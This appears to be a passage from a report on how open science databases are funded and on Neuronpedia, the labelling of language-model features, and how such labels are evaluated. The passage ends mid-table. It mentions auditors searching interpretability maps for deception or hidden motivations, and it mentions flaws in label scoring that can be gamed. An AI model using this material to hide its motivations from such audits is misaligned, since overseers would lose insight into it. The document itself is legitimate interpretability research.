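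Zooniverse has had grants from at least five US federal agencies, but they all belong to one government, and most of them faced cuts or layoffs at the same time in 2025. Zooniverse's British partners give it some protection against such cuts that another American agency could not.

### TAIR and the move to subscriptions

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) collects what biologists know about the genes of a small weed they use as a model for other plants. The NSF began funding it in 1999 and decided in 2009 to phase out its support. The grant ended in 2013.

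TAIR's staff set up a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began selling subscriptions to universities, companies and individuals. People without a subscription could view a limited number of pages, and TAIR made its data free to download after about a year. The delay gives institutions a reason to pay, since laboratories planning experiments want recent findings, but everyone can still get most of the data eventually.

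The change to subscriptions kept the database running. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* credits subscriptions from users around the world with supporting a decade of work. It also describes the first major overhaul of TAIR's infrastructure since 2011, so subscriptions seem to have paid for steady curation more easily than for rebuilding the software.

People whose institutions don't subscribe can look up a few genes, but they can't freely analyse the newest data, and other databases can't freely copy that data. A subscription works only if enough people need the database often. TAIR serves a large field, and many of its users work at universities that already pay for journals. A database for a few dozen specialists would have to charge each of them far more.

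TAIR had about four years to prepare. Oliver, Lock and colleagues (2016) warned in *Model organism databases* that policy changes at major funding agencies threatened other such databases, and argued that they needed support from both funders and users. FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, had begun collecting voluntary fees from its users but had much less warning when its grant stopped.

### FlyBase loses its grant

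FlyBase has collected data on fly genes, mutations and laboratory stocks since 1992, with money from NIH's genome institute. The grant went to Harvard, which passed some of it on to teams at Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and the University of Cambridge in England. NIH's record of the *FlyBase* grant shows an award of $2,127,948 for 2024 and an end date of January 2029.

The US government cancelled the FlyBase grant in May 2025, 13 months after it began. Officials accused Harvard of tolerating discrimination and antisemitic harassment on its campus, and they cancelled the university's other federal grants too. They had no complaint about FlyBase itself. Norbert Perrimon, who led the grant, said in The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations* that it made up about 90% of the database's funding. The grant paid for the website and about 16 employees.

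FlyBase also could not use the fees it had already collected, because Harvard had recorded them as income on the grant and they were frozen with it. A database that wants an emergency reserve therefore needs to keep the money where a dispute over its main grant can't affect it.

Harvard covered the salaries for a few months and then stopped. On 11 August it told eight employees, about a third of the FlyBase team, that it was laying them off. Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, said in The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* that the website could stay up for longer but would "quickly get stale" without further work.

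The other teams found temporary money. FlyBase (2025) told its users that Cambridge had enough for one or two years from European fly laboratories, the university and Wellcome, a British charity. Indiana could continue for a year with reserve funds and an NIH supplement to a neighbouring collection of live flies. By October the American teams had also raised about $150,000 from the research community, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. That was about 7% of the grant's annual value. Larger gifts helped, including one from Seemay Chou, Jed McCaleb and The Navigation Fund. One donor had learned of the problem from The Transmitter's reporting, which other databases can't count on.

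In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that cancelling Harvard's funding was unconstitutional. Most of the university's money soon returned, but FlyBase's did not until March 2026. By then several people with long experience of the database had left. The interruption lasted about ten months, so a reserve equal to one year's spending would have covered it.

The restored grant covers only the American teams. NIH had ended payments to foreign partners, so Cambridge still has no NIH money for most of FlyBase's new curation. UK grants support some related work, such as Gene Ontology annotation. FlyBase now asks laboratories everywhere to contribute £200, €200 or $250 a year per fly researcher, and warns that without this money it will be "frozen in its current state". The International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026) reports that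 Steven Marygold, a FlyBase curator, is coordinating plans for a subscription model.

Replacing the full 2024 grant would take about 8,500 researchers paying $250 each. FlyBase serves more than 4,000 laboratories, so that is about two people in each. Cambridge needs less than the full grant. But a laboratory can use FlyBase without contributing, so each may hope that others will pay. TAIR's subscriptions reduce this problem by limiting what non-payers can see.

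FlyBase is still running in late 2026. Its *2026 Release Schedule* (2026) lists four planned releases for the year, the last on 17 December, and its *Papers with technical advances* has entries up to November. By 2028, the team aims to finish moving its data into the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines databases on several laboratory species. This should save money on software, but people will still have to read the papers about flies.

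Other databases would also be affected if curation stopped. Virtual Fly Brain, an atlas of the fly's nervous system, has separate funding from Wellcome but takes its gene and stock records from FlyBase. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026) explains that if FlyBase froze, the atlas would stop receiving new data from it. The atlas could seem to work normally for some time while part of its content went out of date.

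### CASP and money from a company it tests

Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure tell the organizers, who publish the protein's amino acid sequence. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structure once it is available. The structure is unpublished when teams submit, so a program can't have memorized it. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions.

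NIH paid for the centre at the University of California, Davis, that handles all this. NIH's record of the grant, titled *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for 2023 and an end date of 31 May 2025. When the money ran out, Google DeepMind paid for about a year of CASP's work. The company had built its reputation in biology on CASP, which its AlphaFold system won by a wide margin in 2020.

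CASP continued after its grant ended. Its *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a full round, with targets released from April to July and a conference from 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at the conference in Rome, including single proteins and immune complexes. It is unclear who will pay for the next round. CASP's website still lists NIH as its sponsor, but that notice may predate the end of the grant.

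Google DeepMind would have found it hard to buy a better CASP score, because the experimental structures come from outside laboratories and CASP publishes all the models and numerical results for other scientists to check. Assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, and competitors may not contact them directly.

A funder could have more influence over what the test includes. Suppose a program gets 90% of single proteins right but only 30% of immune complexes, in which an antibody or similar molecule attaches to its target. Its average is 60% if the two count equally, but rises to 90% if the organizers drop immune complexes, without anyone changing a score. Assessors may also add new measures, and the choice of measure can favour one program over another.

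The 2026 round shows no sign of this kind of favouritism. The organizers introduced a separate category for immune complexes because current deep-learning methods do badly on them, and they focused the rest of the round on other weaknesses. They also say that results from 2024 suggest performance has plateaued, which would not help anyone sell such programs.

But good behaviour in one round doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If the next round depends on one company's decision, the organizers have a reason to avoid offending that company, and outsiders can't easily tell what the organizers chose not to do. CASP's scientific advisory board also includes John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold and whom the website lists under Google DeepMind, and David Baker, whose laboratory developed Rosetta and Foldit. Expert advisers without a stake in the field would be hard to find, so a board that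 includes rivals may be the best available protection.

A company may also lose interest. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team, and that Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic in June. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised, because the company had chosen the problem as a clear test of its abilities and had passed. That success may have weakened the company's reason for supporting CASP. A one-year gift also covers only half of CASP's two-year cycle, so the organizers could finish one round without knowing whether they could afford another.

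An AI developer that paid for a public map of its own model would have a similar conflict, and more control. CASP gets its answers from laboratories that the funder doesn't run, but only the developer can give outsiders access to a closed model's internals. The developer could therefore influence which layers or features appear on the map without altering any label. If several developers funded the map together and paid for several years up front, each would have less power over the result.

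### Comparing the sources of money

All four projects have combined several kinds of funding, and each kind has its own weakness:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Can pay a whole team and keep access free | May end early, and often favours new work over upkeep | Zooniverse, FlyBase |
| Subscriptions | Income doesn't depend on one funder's decision | People who don't pay get less or wait longer | TAIR |
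| Host institution | Can cover a gap quickly | May withdraw, or lose its own funding | FlyBase at Harvard |
| Donations | Can arrive quickly and keep access free | Amounts are hard to predict | FlyBase after 2025 |
| Company gift | One decision can save a project | The company may have an interest in the results or change its priorities | CASP |

Host institutions do well in Attwood and colleagues' figures, but FlyBase lost its grant because of its host. Its teams in Indiana and Cambridge could continue because they had separate employers and could raise money locally. Dividing a project among institutions helps only if the money is divided too, and nearly all of FlyBase's money had passed through Harvard.

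Subscriptions are the best-tested alternative to grants among these cases, but they would be a poor fit for a map used in safety audits. Outside researchers need to check an auditor's evidence, which would be harder if only subscribers could read the full map. Donations and gifts keep access open, but they are better suited to getting a project through a bad year than to paying curators for ten years. A public map would probably still need a long grant or a permanent host, and a separate reserve.

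Imker's *Sustainability during instability* (2025) found that recent changes in US funding had affected long-lived databases before any closed. Imker interviewed people from nine of them, who described sudden losses of support, more competition for money and effort diverted from their normal work. In a community-built map of model internals, curators who had to spend their time appealing for funds would have less time to check labels.

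### What a copy of the data can save

If a host fails, an open licence lets other people copy and republish its data without asking permission. They also need a full export, because copying a large database page by page is slow and may miss information that the website doesn't display. FlyBase's *Current Release Data* (2026) offers two kinds of file that a successor would want, a copy of the entire database with each release and smaller tables of genes, names and functions.

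Another institution could load that copy onto its own server and keep the same gene identifiers, so references in old papers would still make sense. TAIR's free data would be less useful in an emergency, because a copy made from them would lack about a year of work.

Neither a licence nor an export preserves the team that maintains a database. Anyone who takes over without the curators has to learn why they made particular decisions, and meanwhile nobody reads the new papers. Corrections also stop, so a wrong label in FlyBase may stay wrong there and wherever it has been copied. Services need upkeep too. FlyBase's tool for searching by sequence is already unavailable, and the site sends users to the Alliance instead.

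AlphaFold shows that much of a project can survive the loss of its team when others have the material and the skills to use it. Before Google DeepMind broke up the team, it released code for running the latest version and made the trained model available for academic research. Independent groups have built their own versions, and Moult expects their work to continue. But a company could not rely on the same release, because the trained model is limited to academic research.

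A frozen map of model internals would age differently from a frozen FlyBase. Biologists keep discovering things about flies, but a released model stays the same, so a correct label for one of its features would still be correct ten years later. Wrong labels would also remain, and auditors would soon be examining newer models that the map didn't cover. For another team to rerun the tests and find the mistakes, an export would need to include the SAEs, the example texts, each label's provenance and the exact version of the model, as well as the labels.

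## Neuronpedia: from a labelling game to a public archive

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 without a grant and paid for the servers himself. He hoped that millions of people would play a word game and that their answers would form a Wikipedia of the neurons inside language models. The game closed in early 2024, but it seems to be the only large attempt so far to have volunteers label a language model.

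### Neurons as puzzles

The game built on work at OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had just used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). OpenAI acknowledged in a summary of the work that the vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. William Saunders, one of the researchers, informally advised Lin on what might be useful to build.

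Each player saw one neuron from GPT-2 Small, along with the texts that activated it most strongly. The player could vote for an existing label, write a new one or skip the neuron. An advanced mode let players test whether their own text activated the neuron. The first campaign covered a single layer.

By its public release, Neuronpedia had become a role-playing game with pixel graphics, levels, potions and a leaderboard. Players wrote labels in Explain Mode and checked other people's in Dig Mode. Digging earned them Bones, which they could spend in a shop on items like hats for their character's pet.

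Players saw the existing labels before they wrote their own, and several early players worried that this influenced their answers. Lin wanted to avoid near-duplicates, because "banana" and "bananas" might split the vote and let a worse label win. Lin also gave a point for skipping, so that people would not vote for a bad label just to score. One player complained that this made the points meaningless.

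### Scoring a label by its predictions

During the beta test, players submitted more than 3,000 labels but cast just over 500 votes, too few to measure the labels' quality. The game therefore scored every new label with a method called simulation, which Saunders had devised for Bills and colleagues' study. A label scores well if a second model can use it to predict where the neuron will be active.

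*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. The researchers first record how strongly the neuron responds to each token in a set of 64-token excerpts. They count negative values as zero and convert the rest to whole numbers up to 10. They then give GPT-4 the label and the texts, but not the recorded values, and it predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. Finally, they calculate the correlation between the actual values a and the predicted values p:

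score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and Σ is the sum over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it. Negative scores, down to −1, mean the predictions tend to rise where the neuron's activity falls.

Suppose a neuron responds to the word "cat", but only after a colour. These are possible values for the text "the black cat sat down":

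| | the | black | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cat with a color before it" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the first label, the model predicts every value correctly, so the label scores 1. The second label describes the neuron better, but it led the model to predict some activity on "black" as well. The actual values average 2 and the predicted ones average 3. Multiplying each token's two differences from these averages and adding up the results gives 70. The squared differences add up to 80 for each row, so the score is 70 ÷ √(80 × 80), or about 0.88.

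Lin used this pair of labels to explain the score's main flaw. The ranking would change if the test included a text on which the neuron does not activate, such as "my old cat sat down". "The word 'cat'" would wrongly predict a 10, while the more precise label would predict only zeros. Over all ten tokens, "the word 'cat'" would score 0.67 and the more precise label 0.88.

The game never made this kind of comparison, because it used only the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly. In the notes to its scoring software, Neuronpedia suggested replacing half of them with random texts. But random texts rarely mention cats, so a good test would need texts chosen to distinguish between the two labels.

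In a real example from the notes, one neuron responded to the letters "she" in "shelled", which the model processes as a separate token. GPT-4 had labelled the neuron "female pronouns and related phrases", and this label scored highest because it led the scoring model to predict activity on "she". A player called turnippls had written a far better label, which scored lower.

Scoring was also expensive. Each score cost Lin about 24 cents at first, and 30 cents according to the later notes. At the higher price, scoring 10,000 labels once would cost about $3,000. Lin limited players to three new labels a day, then raised the limit to ten. Some players wanted to do more, but the project could not afford to score the extra labels.

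### What it meant to beat GPT-4

More than half of the labels from the beta test scored higher than GPT-4's. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) gives a final total of over 10,000 labels, half of which beat GPT-4's. An earlier progress report to donors listed about 20,000 labels and 10,000 checks in Dig Mode, but the 20,000 may include machine-written labels.

Players won half the time, which is what we would expect if they and GPT-4 were equally good. They also had some advantages, since they could read the existing labels, skip difficult neurons and try again with different wording. GPT-4's labels had also set a low standard. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) puts their average score in the original study at 0.15. That study used a larger version of GPT-2 than the game did, and OpenAI's method worked less well on larger models, so GPT-4's average in the game may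 have been somewhat higher.

Like Foldit's players, some Neuronpedia players openly played for the score. In the comments, one player explained that they had resubmitted a slightly worse label because the better one hadn't beaten GPT-4. Another kept rewording an answer because GPT-4's label missed something important but still ranked first. A third held the top score for a neuron but thought someone else's label was better. These comments don't show how often this happened, but they suggest that at least some winning labels were not the best available.

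The score still had some value. A label with no predictive power is unlikely to score well, and keeping the higher-scoring of two labels probably improves a collection on average. But we can't use the players' 10,000 labels to judge how well people describe neurons, because the game had no independent check on the score.

### Why Lin closed the game

When the game opened to the public, Lin listed its most significant flaws, starting with the score. One possible remedy was to use players' judgements from Dig Mode. Players had already checked more than 2,000 labels there, but Lin had not had time to connect their judgements to the scores. Other players' judgements would also arrive too late to give anyone immediate feedback.

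Another problem was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. Three outside researchers had supplied sparse autoencoder features, which were usually clearer, but only about 3,000 of these were ever active, and around 800 of those were rather weak. Newcomers also went too quickly from the tutorial to real neurons, without practice puzzles in between.

The last flaw was a conflict between fun and usefulness. A game designer can keep people playing with thousands of easy puzzles, but researchers also need labels for the difficult neurons. Lin also pointed out that Wordle has a definite solution, which makes winning feel fair. Neuronpedia's puzzles had no single right answer, and a player who gave a good answer could still lose.

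Lin closed the game in early 2024, influenced by Joseph Bloom, a researcher who trained sparse autoencoders. Lin had hoped to use the players' labels to train models that explain neurons, but came to think that this served only one part of one research question, while a site that stored and displayed features could help many more researchers. In Neuronpedia's funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin wrote that the new plan was inspired by databases where biologists share data on genes, proteins and diseases.

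The players had also produced few labels compared with the number of features. Bloom's first contribution added about 295,000 features, all from GPT-2 Small. The players' 10,000 labels would have covered only about 3% of them, even if each had described a different feature.

Machine labelling soon became much cheaper as well. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open AI tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the lower price, the 30 cents that Neuronpedia spent on scoring one player's label would buy roughly 350 machine labels.

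### From personal funds to Anthropic

Lin's first outside money was $2,500 from Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. Austin Chen, who made the grant, estimated that the work done so far would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Lin then received a $25,000 grant from EV, a charity in the effective altruism movement. This was probably the three-month grant that was about to run out when the game opened to the public.

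By 9 February 2024, this money had run out, and Lin was again paying for the project personally while working more than 70 hours a week. Lin asked donors for $250,000 to cover a year, including about $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, then funded the project for a year.

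In late 2026, Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, Anthropic and the AI safety fund AISTOF among its supporters. The list also includes Decode Research, the organization that Lin and Bloom's project grew into. Neuronpedia no longer depends on a single short grant, but the list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much losing one funder would hurt it.

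Decode Research later asked Manifund's donors to pay for the computing needed to produce pages about features, because none of its grants from other funders covered that work. It also accepts donations from the public.

### Forty models and thousands of machine labels for every human one

When Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, the site covered 11 models. It had more than 50 million labels, about 5,000 times as many as players had written, and more than three billion records of activity on example texts. In late 2026 it lists 40 models and holds over five terabytes of data. Visitors can search features by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text and see which features respond most strongly. They can also amplify features and see how the model's answers change.

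All 40 are models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic gives Neuronpedia money and research tools, but the list doesn't include Claude.

AI developers supply much of the most visible material. Neuronpedia features nine releases, five of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Alibaba, universities, smaller companies and independent researchers have also contributed. One researcher, David Chanin, supplied five of the 35 releases. The content therefore depends heavily on which models these groups choose to study. Anthropic is both a funder and a leading supplier, so it could influence what the site promotes, although its tools may be prominent simply because many researchers want them.

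Neuronpedia users can now add a label to a feature by choosing a method and a model and pressing a button. On the page for a feature in one of Meta's Llama models, a Google model's label is "lens". An OpenAI model wrote a longer label about camera equipment, and the page lists the user who requested it. The page also records which method and model produced each label, much as evidence codes in biology record the kind of evidence behind a gene's listed function. Some labels, however, have no test result. GPT-4 Turbo linked one GPT-2 feature to phrases such as "let us know", and that feature's page shows "No Scores".

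People still influence machine-written labels through the instructions they give. When Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the usual instructions produced unhelpful labels such as "snippets of code". The team wrote new instructions, which led to more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Lin, Chanin and Hanna describe this change in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) and warn that the release as a whole is not yet fully validated.

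The code and data are openly licensed, so other researchers can download the data in bulk or run a private copy of the whole site. Lin spent two months preparing the code for this, with most other major changes on hold, and still thought poor documentation was the biggest risk. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a study of how to generate better labels, took its features and example texts from one of these exports. The paper notes that no demographic data exist for the contributors, so nobody can check whether they are as unrepresentative as Zooniverse's volunteers.

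Neurons have recently returned to the site. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million "community explanations". There are about 130 times as many of these explanations as labels collected by the game, so machines probably wrote most of them.

The announcement came as several researchers were reconsidering whether neurons are too confusing to label. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Curt Tigges had previously led the science at Decode Research. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated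 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Neuronpedia's players would probably have missed the connection too, since they also saw only texts that activated a neuron. Some neurons that seemed incoherent to them might have made more sense if the game had shown how each one affected the model's output.

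### What outsiders can contribute now

Visitors can do more detailed work with attribution graphs, such as the one that runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs and a page on Neuronpedia where anyone can generate, annotate and share them. It also invited the public to examine graphs Anthropic had not yet analysed.

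A new graph is hard to read. As *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* explains, somebody has to look through the example texts for each important feature, label the feature and group it with related ones. Users can then change a feature's strength and see whether the answer changes, a test of their interpretation that the old game did not have.

Outsiders have also extended the method. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China, added attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, to the graphs for one small model. Those graphs can also show why a feature draws on an earlier word. Michael Kenney, who has a background in the physical sciences, wrote a program that uses a method from systems biology to search the graphs for small patterns of connections.

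Lin and colleagues list several other community projects. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field, built a tool for repeating published experiments on different models and used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic study in six models. Melissa Wessel made a page for comparing two Neuronpedia features side by side. Visitors can also add links to papers, software, videos and replications to Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a map of the field.

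In July 2026, Neuronpedia asked for help preparing the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for interpreting what happens inside a model, for more models, especially larger ones. It had already prepared the tool for 36. This work requires computing power and technical skill, whereas Lin had designed the game for people with neither. Anyone can still request a machine-written label or add a link, but most of the contributions Neuronpedia highlights now come from people who can program.

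People without that training might instead judge machine-written labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that such judgements can be noisy and expensive, and develop a cheaper and more accurate way to collect them.

*How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* also suggests bringing back human labelling for a small share of features. Software would first measure the similarity of the words around each feature's strongest activations. Features with an obvious pattern would go to a cheap program, and more complicated ones to a leading language model. People would label only the features that showed no clear pattern. Nobody has tested this plan, and it would give volunteers the kind of neuron that Neuronpedia's players most often called "a mess".

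## How well feature labels describe what features do

The case for bringing people back as labellers depends on how good machine-written labels are. Neuronpedia tests many of its labels with a version of EleutherAI's software, which scores each label as a prediction. Other researchers have since tested both the labels and the scores. Some of the faults they found are in the features themselves, so rewording the labels would not fix them.

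### Three ways to test a label

Paulo and colleagues tested their pipeline's labels by having a language model use them to predict where each feature is active. In the detection test, the model read a few excerpts at a time and picked the ones it expected to activate the feature. Typically, 100 of the excerpts did activate it, spread evenly over its range of strengths, and 100 did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

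Fuzzing tests individual words. The software marks some words in each excerpt, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others, and the model judges whether the marked words fit the label. A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One label that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The model recognized the right verbs once the software had marked them, but almost any English text contains such verbs, so the label didn't help the model identify which texts activate the feature.

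Detection and fuzzing cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features with an open model, at least five times less than the simulation method from Neuronpedia's game. But they only test which texts activate a feature. To test what the feature does, the pipeline cuts a text off at the first word that activates it and has the studied model continue the text twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. Another model reads both continuations, and the software calculates

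score = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text)]

where p is the probability the reading model gives to the label after seeing the text. If strengthening the feature raises this probability from 1% to 4%, that text contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A very strong push can make any feature look simple, because the model may produce the same words every time, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength.

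The pipeline writes separate labels for this test, based on the words the feature makes more likely. In one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature in that layer made the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no equally simple pattern.

### High scores for poor labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough check of machine-written labels. It tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6%. The researchers had another model write sentences that fitted each label, and searched ordinary text for words that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words where the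 labels predicted activity, and the labels covered only half of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

These labels had scored well because the original test used only ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

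Huang and colleagues also tested what the neurons did. For example, they took a prompt about one country's capital, gave neurons with location labels the values they had in a prompt about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The neurons were from an old model, and SAE features usually have clearer patterns, but a score with the same weakness can still miss bad feature labels.

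Newer scores have other weaknesses. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a program could pass Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 Small without reading the labels. Correctly marked excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and incorrectly marked ones had 3.6, because the software chose the two numbers by different rules. A program given the number of marks in the incorrect excerpts scored 0.969 by counting marks, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. On 500 new features, a similar program given only the marks scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

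When Chen removed the clue, the score of the model used for the retest did not fall, so the language models were not necessarily counting marks. Chen also found no evidence that the flaw had changed the ranking of features. In a fairer test on 49 features, with excerpts cut at random places, predictions from the right labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' activity, compared with 0.01 when the labels were shuffled. The labels therefore contain information, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is poor evidence of how much.

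### A network that has learned nothing

Even a fair score may not measure what an auditor needs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (adjustable numbers), and replaced the weights with random ones. The resulting networks had learned nothing and could not predict text. The team trained SAEs on them, had a language model label the features, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random network overlapped with those for the original. They should have been much lower if they measured how well an SAE captures what a model has learned.

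The labels for the random networks may well have been correct. Even a random network processes the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "bridge", and a labeller can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this regularity matters when they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word and the fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

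The random network is a control, like Galaxy Zoo's mirrored images. It removes learning, which researchers want to measure, to test whether the scores change. They barely changed, so a high score can't show that a feature represents something the model learned. An auditor needs a feature for the idea of deception rather than for the word "deceive", but fuzzing could give both the same score.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few, a difference the scores missed. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. And they are lower for features with no pattern at all. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels for an SAE with random directions had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE.

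*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point. Its labels scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. This small gap is less of a problem for SAEs than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a direction can move a long way towards a useful one by turning 37 degrees. When the team froze the encoder at random values, which leaves much less room for learning, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

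Their test with artificial data is more worrying for auditors. The team generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Real features may be easier or harder to find, but this result suggests an SAE would miss things like a hidden motivation that shows up in few texts.

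### Different features from the same model

A map also depends on the seed, the random numbers from which the SAE's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted two matched features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this standard, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features, while two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

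Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were probably poor features, since features that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better-scoring labels. But some were easy to describe. One feature with no match in the other SAE it was compared with responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection.

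A third of the cell types in the hemibrain did not recur in FlyWire, but those maps came from two different flies. SAEs trained with different seeds can differ even when they map the same model. Each label can be correct for its own feature, so checking labels one at a time would not reveal these differences. If an auditor searches one map for a concept and finds nothing, a map made with another seed might still contain it. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its first Gemma Scope collection, so that collection can't show how much another seed would have changed the results.

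### Silent where the label says active

Some features look reliable but fail to activate in particular cases for no obvious reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with spelling, because it is easy to check which words start with S. One Gemma feature was active on most words starting with S, and anyone reading its top examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it was not active on "short", where another feature, which responded to that word in its various spellings, was active instead.

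The cause is the penalty that keeps most of an SAE's features inactive. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the word and one for its first letter. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing diagonally between them reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The SAE loses no accuracy, because "short" always starts with S. Training therefore favours the diagonal feature, and the general feature for words starting with S stays inactive on "short".

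Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They confirmed it by switching off the "short" feature, which made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off no longer had this effect once they had removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer features active at once. A "deception" feature could have similar gaps, and the missing cases might be ones an auditor cares about.

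A feature can also miss the content its label describes more often in some languages than in others. Serbian is useful for testing this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other exactly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) looked up Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma 3 27B and kept the features whose labels described a topic or meaning. These features missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The fourfold figure may be too high, because Karne had chosen features that were active on both English and Russian versions of a sentence.

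Neuronpedia had labels from both a Claude model and a Gemini model, and neither set indicated when a feature worked badly in Serbian. An auditor would therefore not have found this problem by checking whether the two models' labels agreed.

### People and machines as labellers

Human labels don't clearly do better on the usual scores. Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 features and compared the results with labels from several models:

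| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
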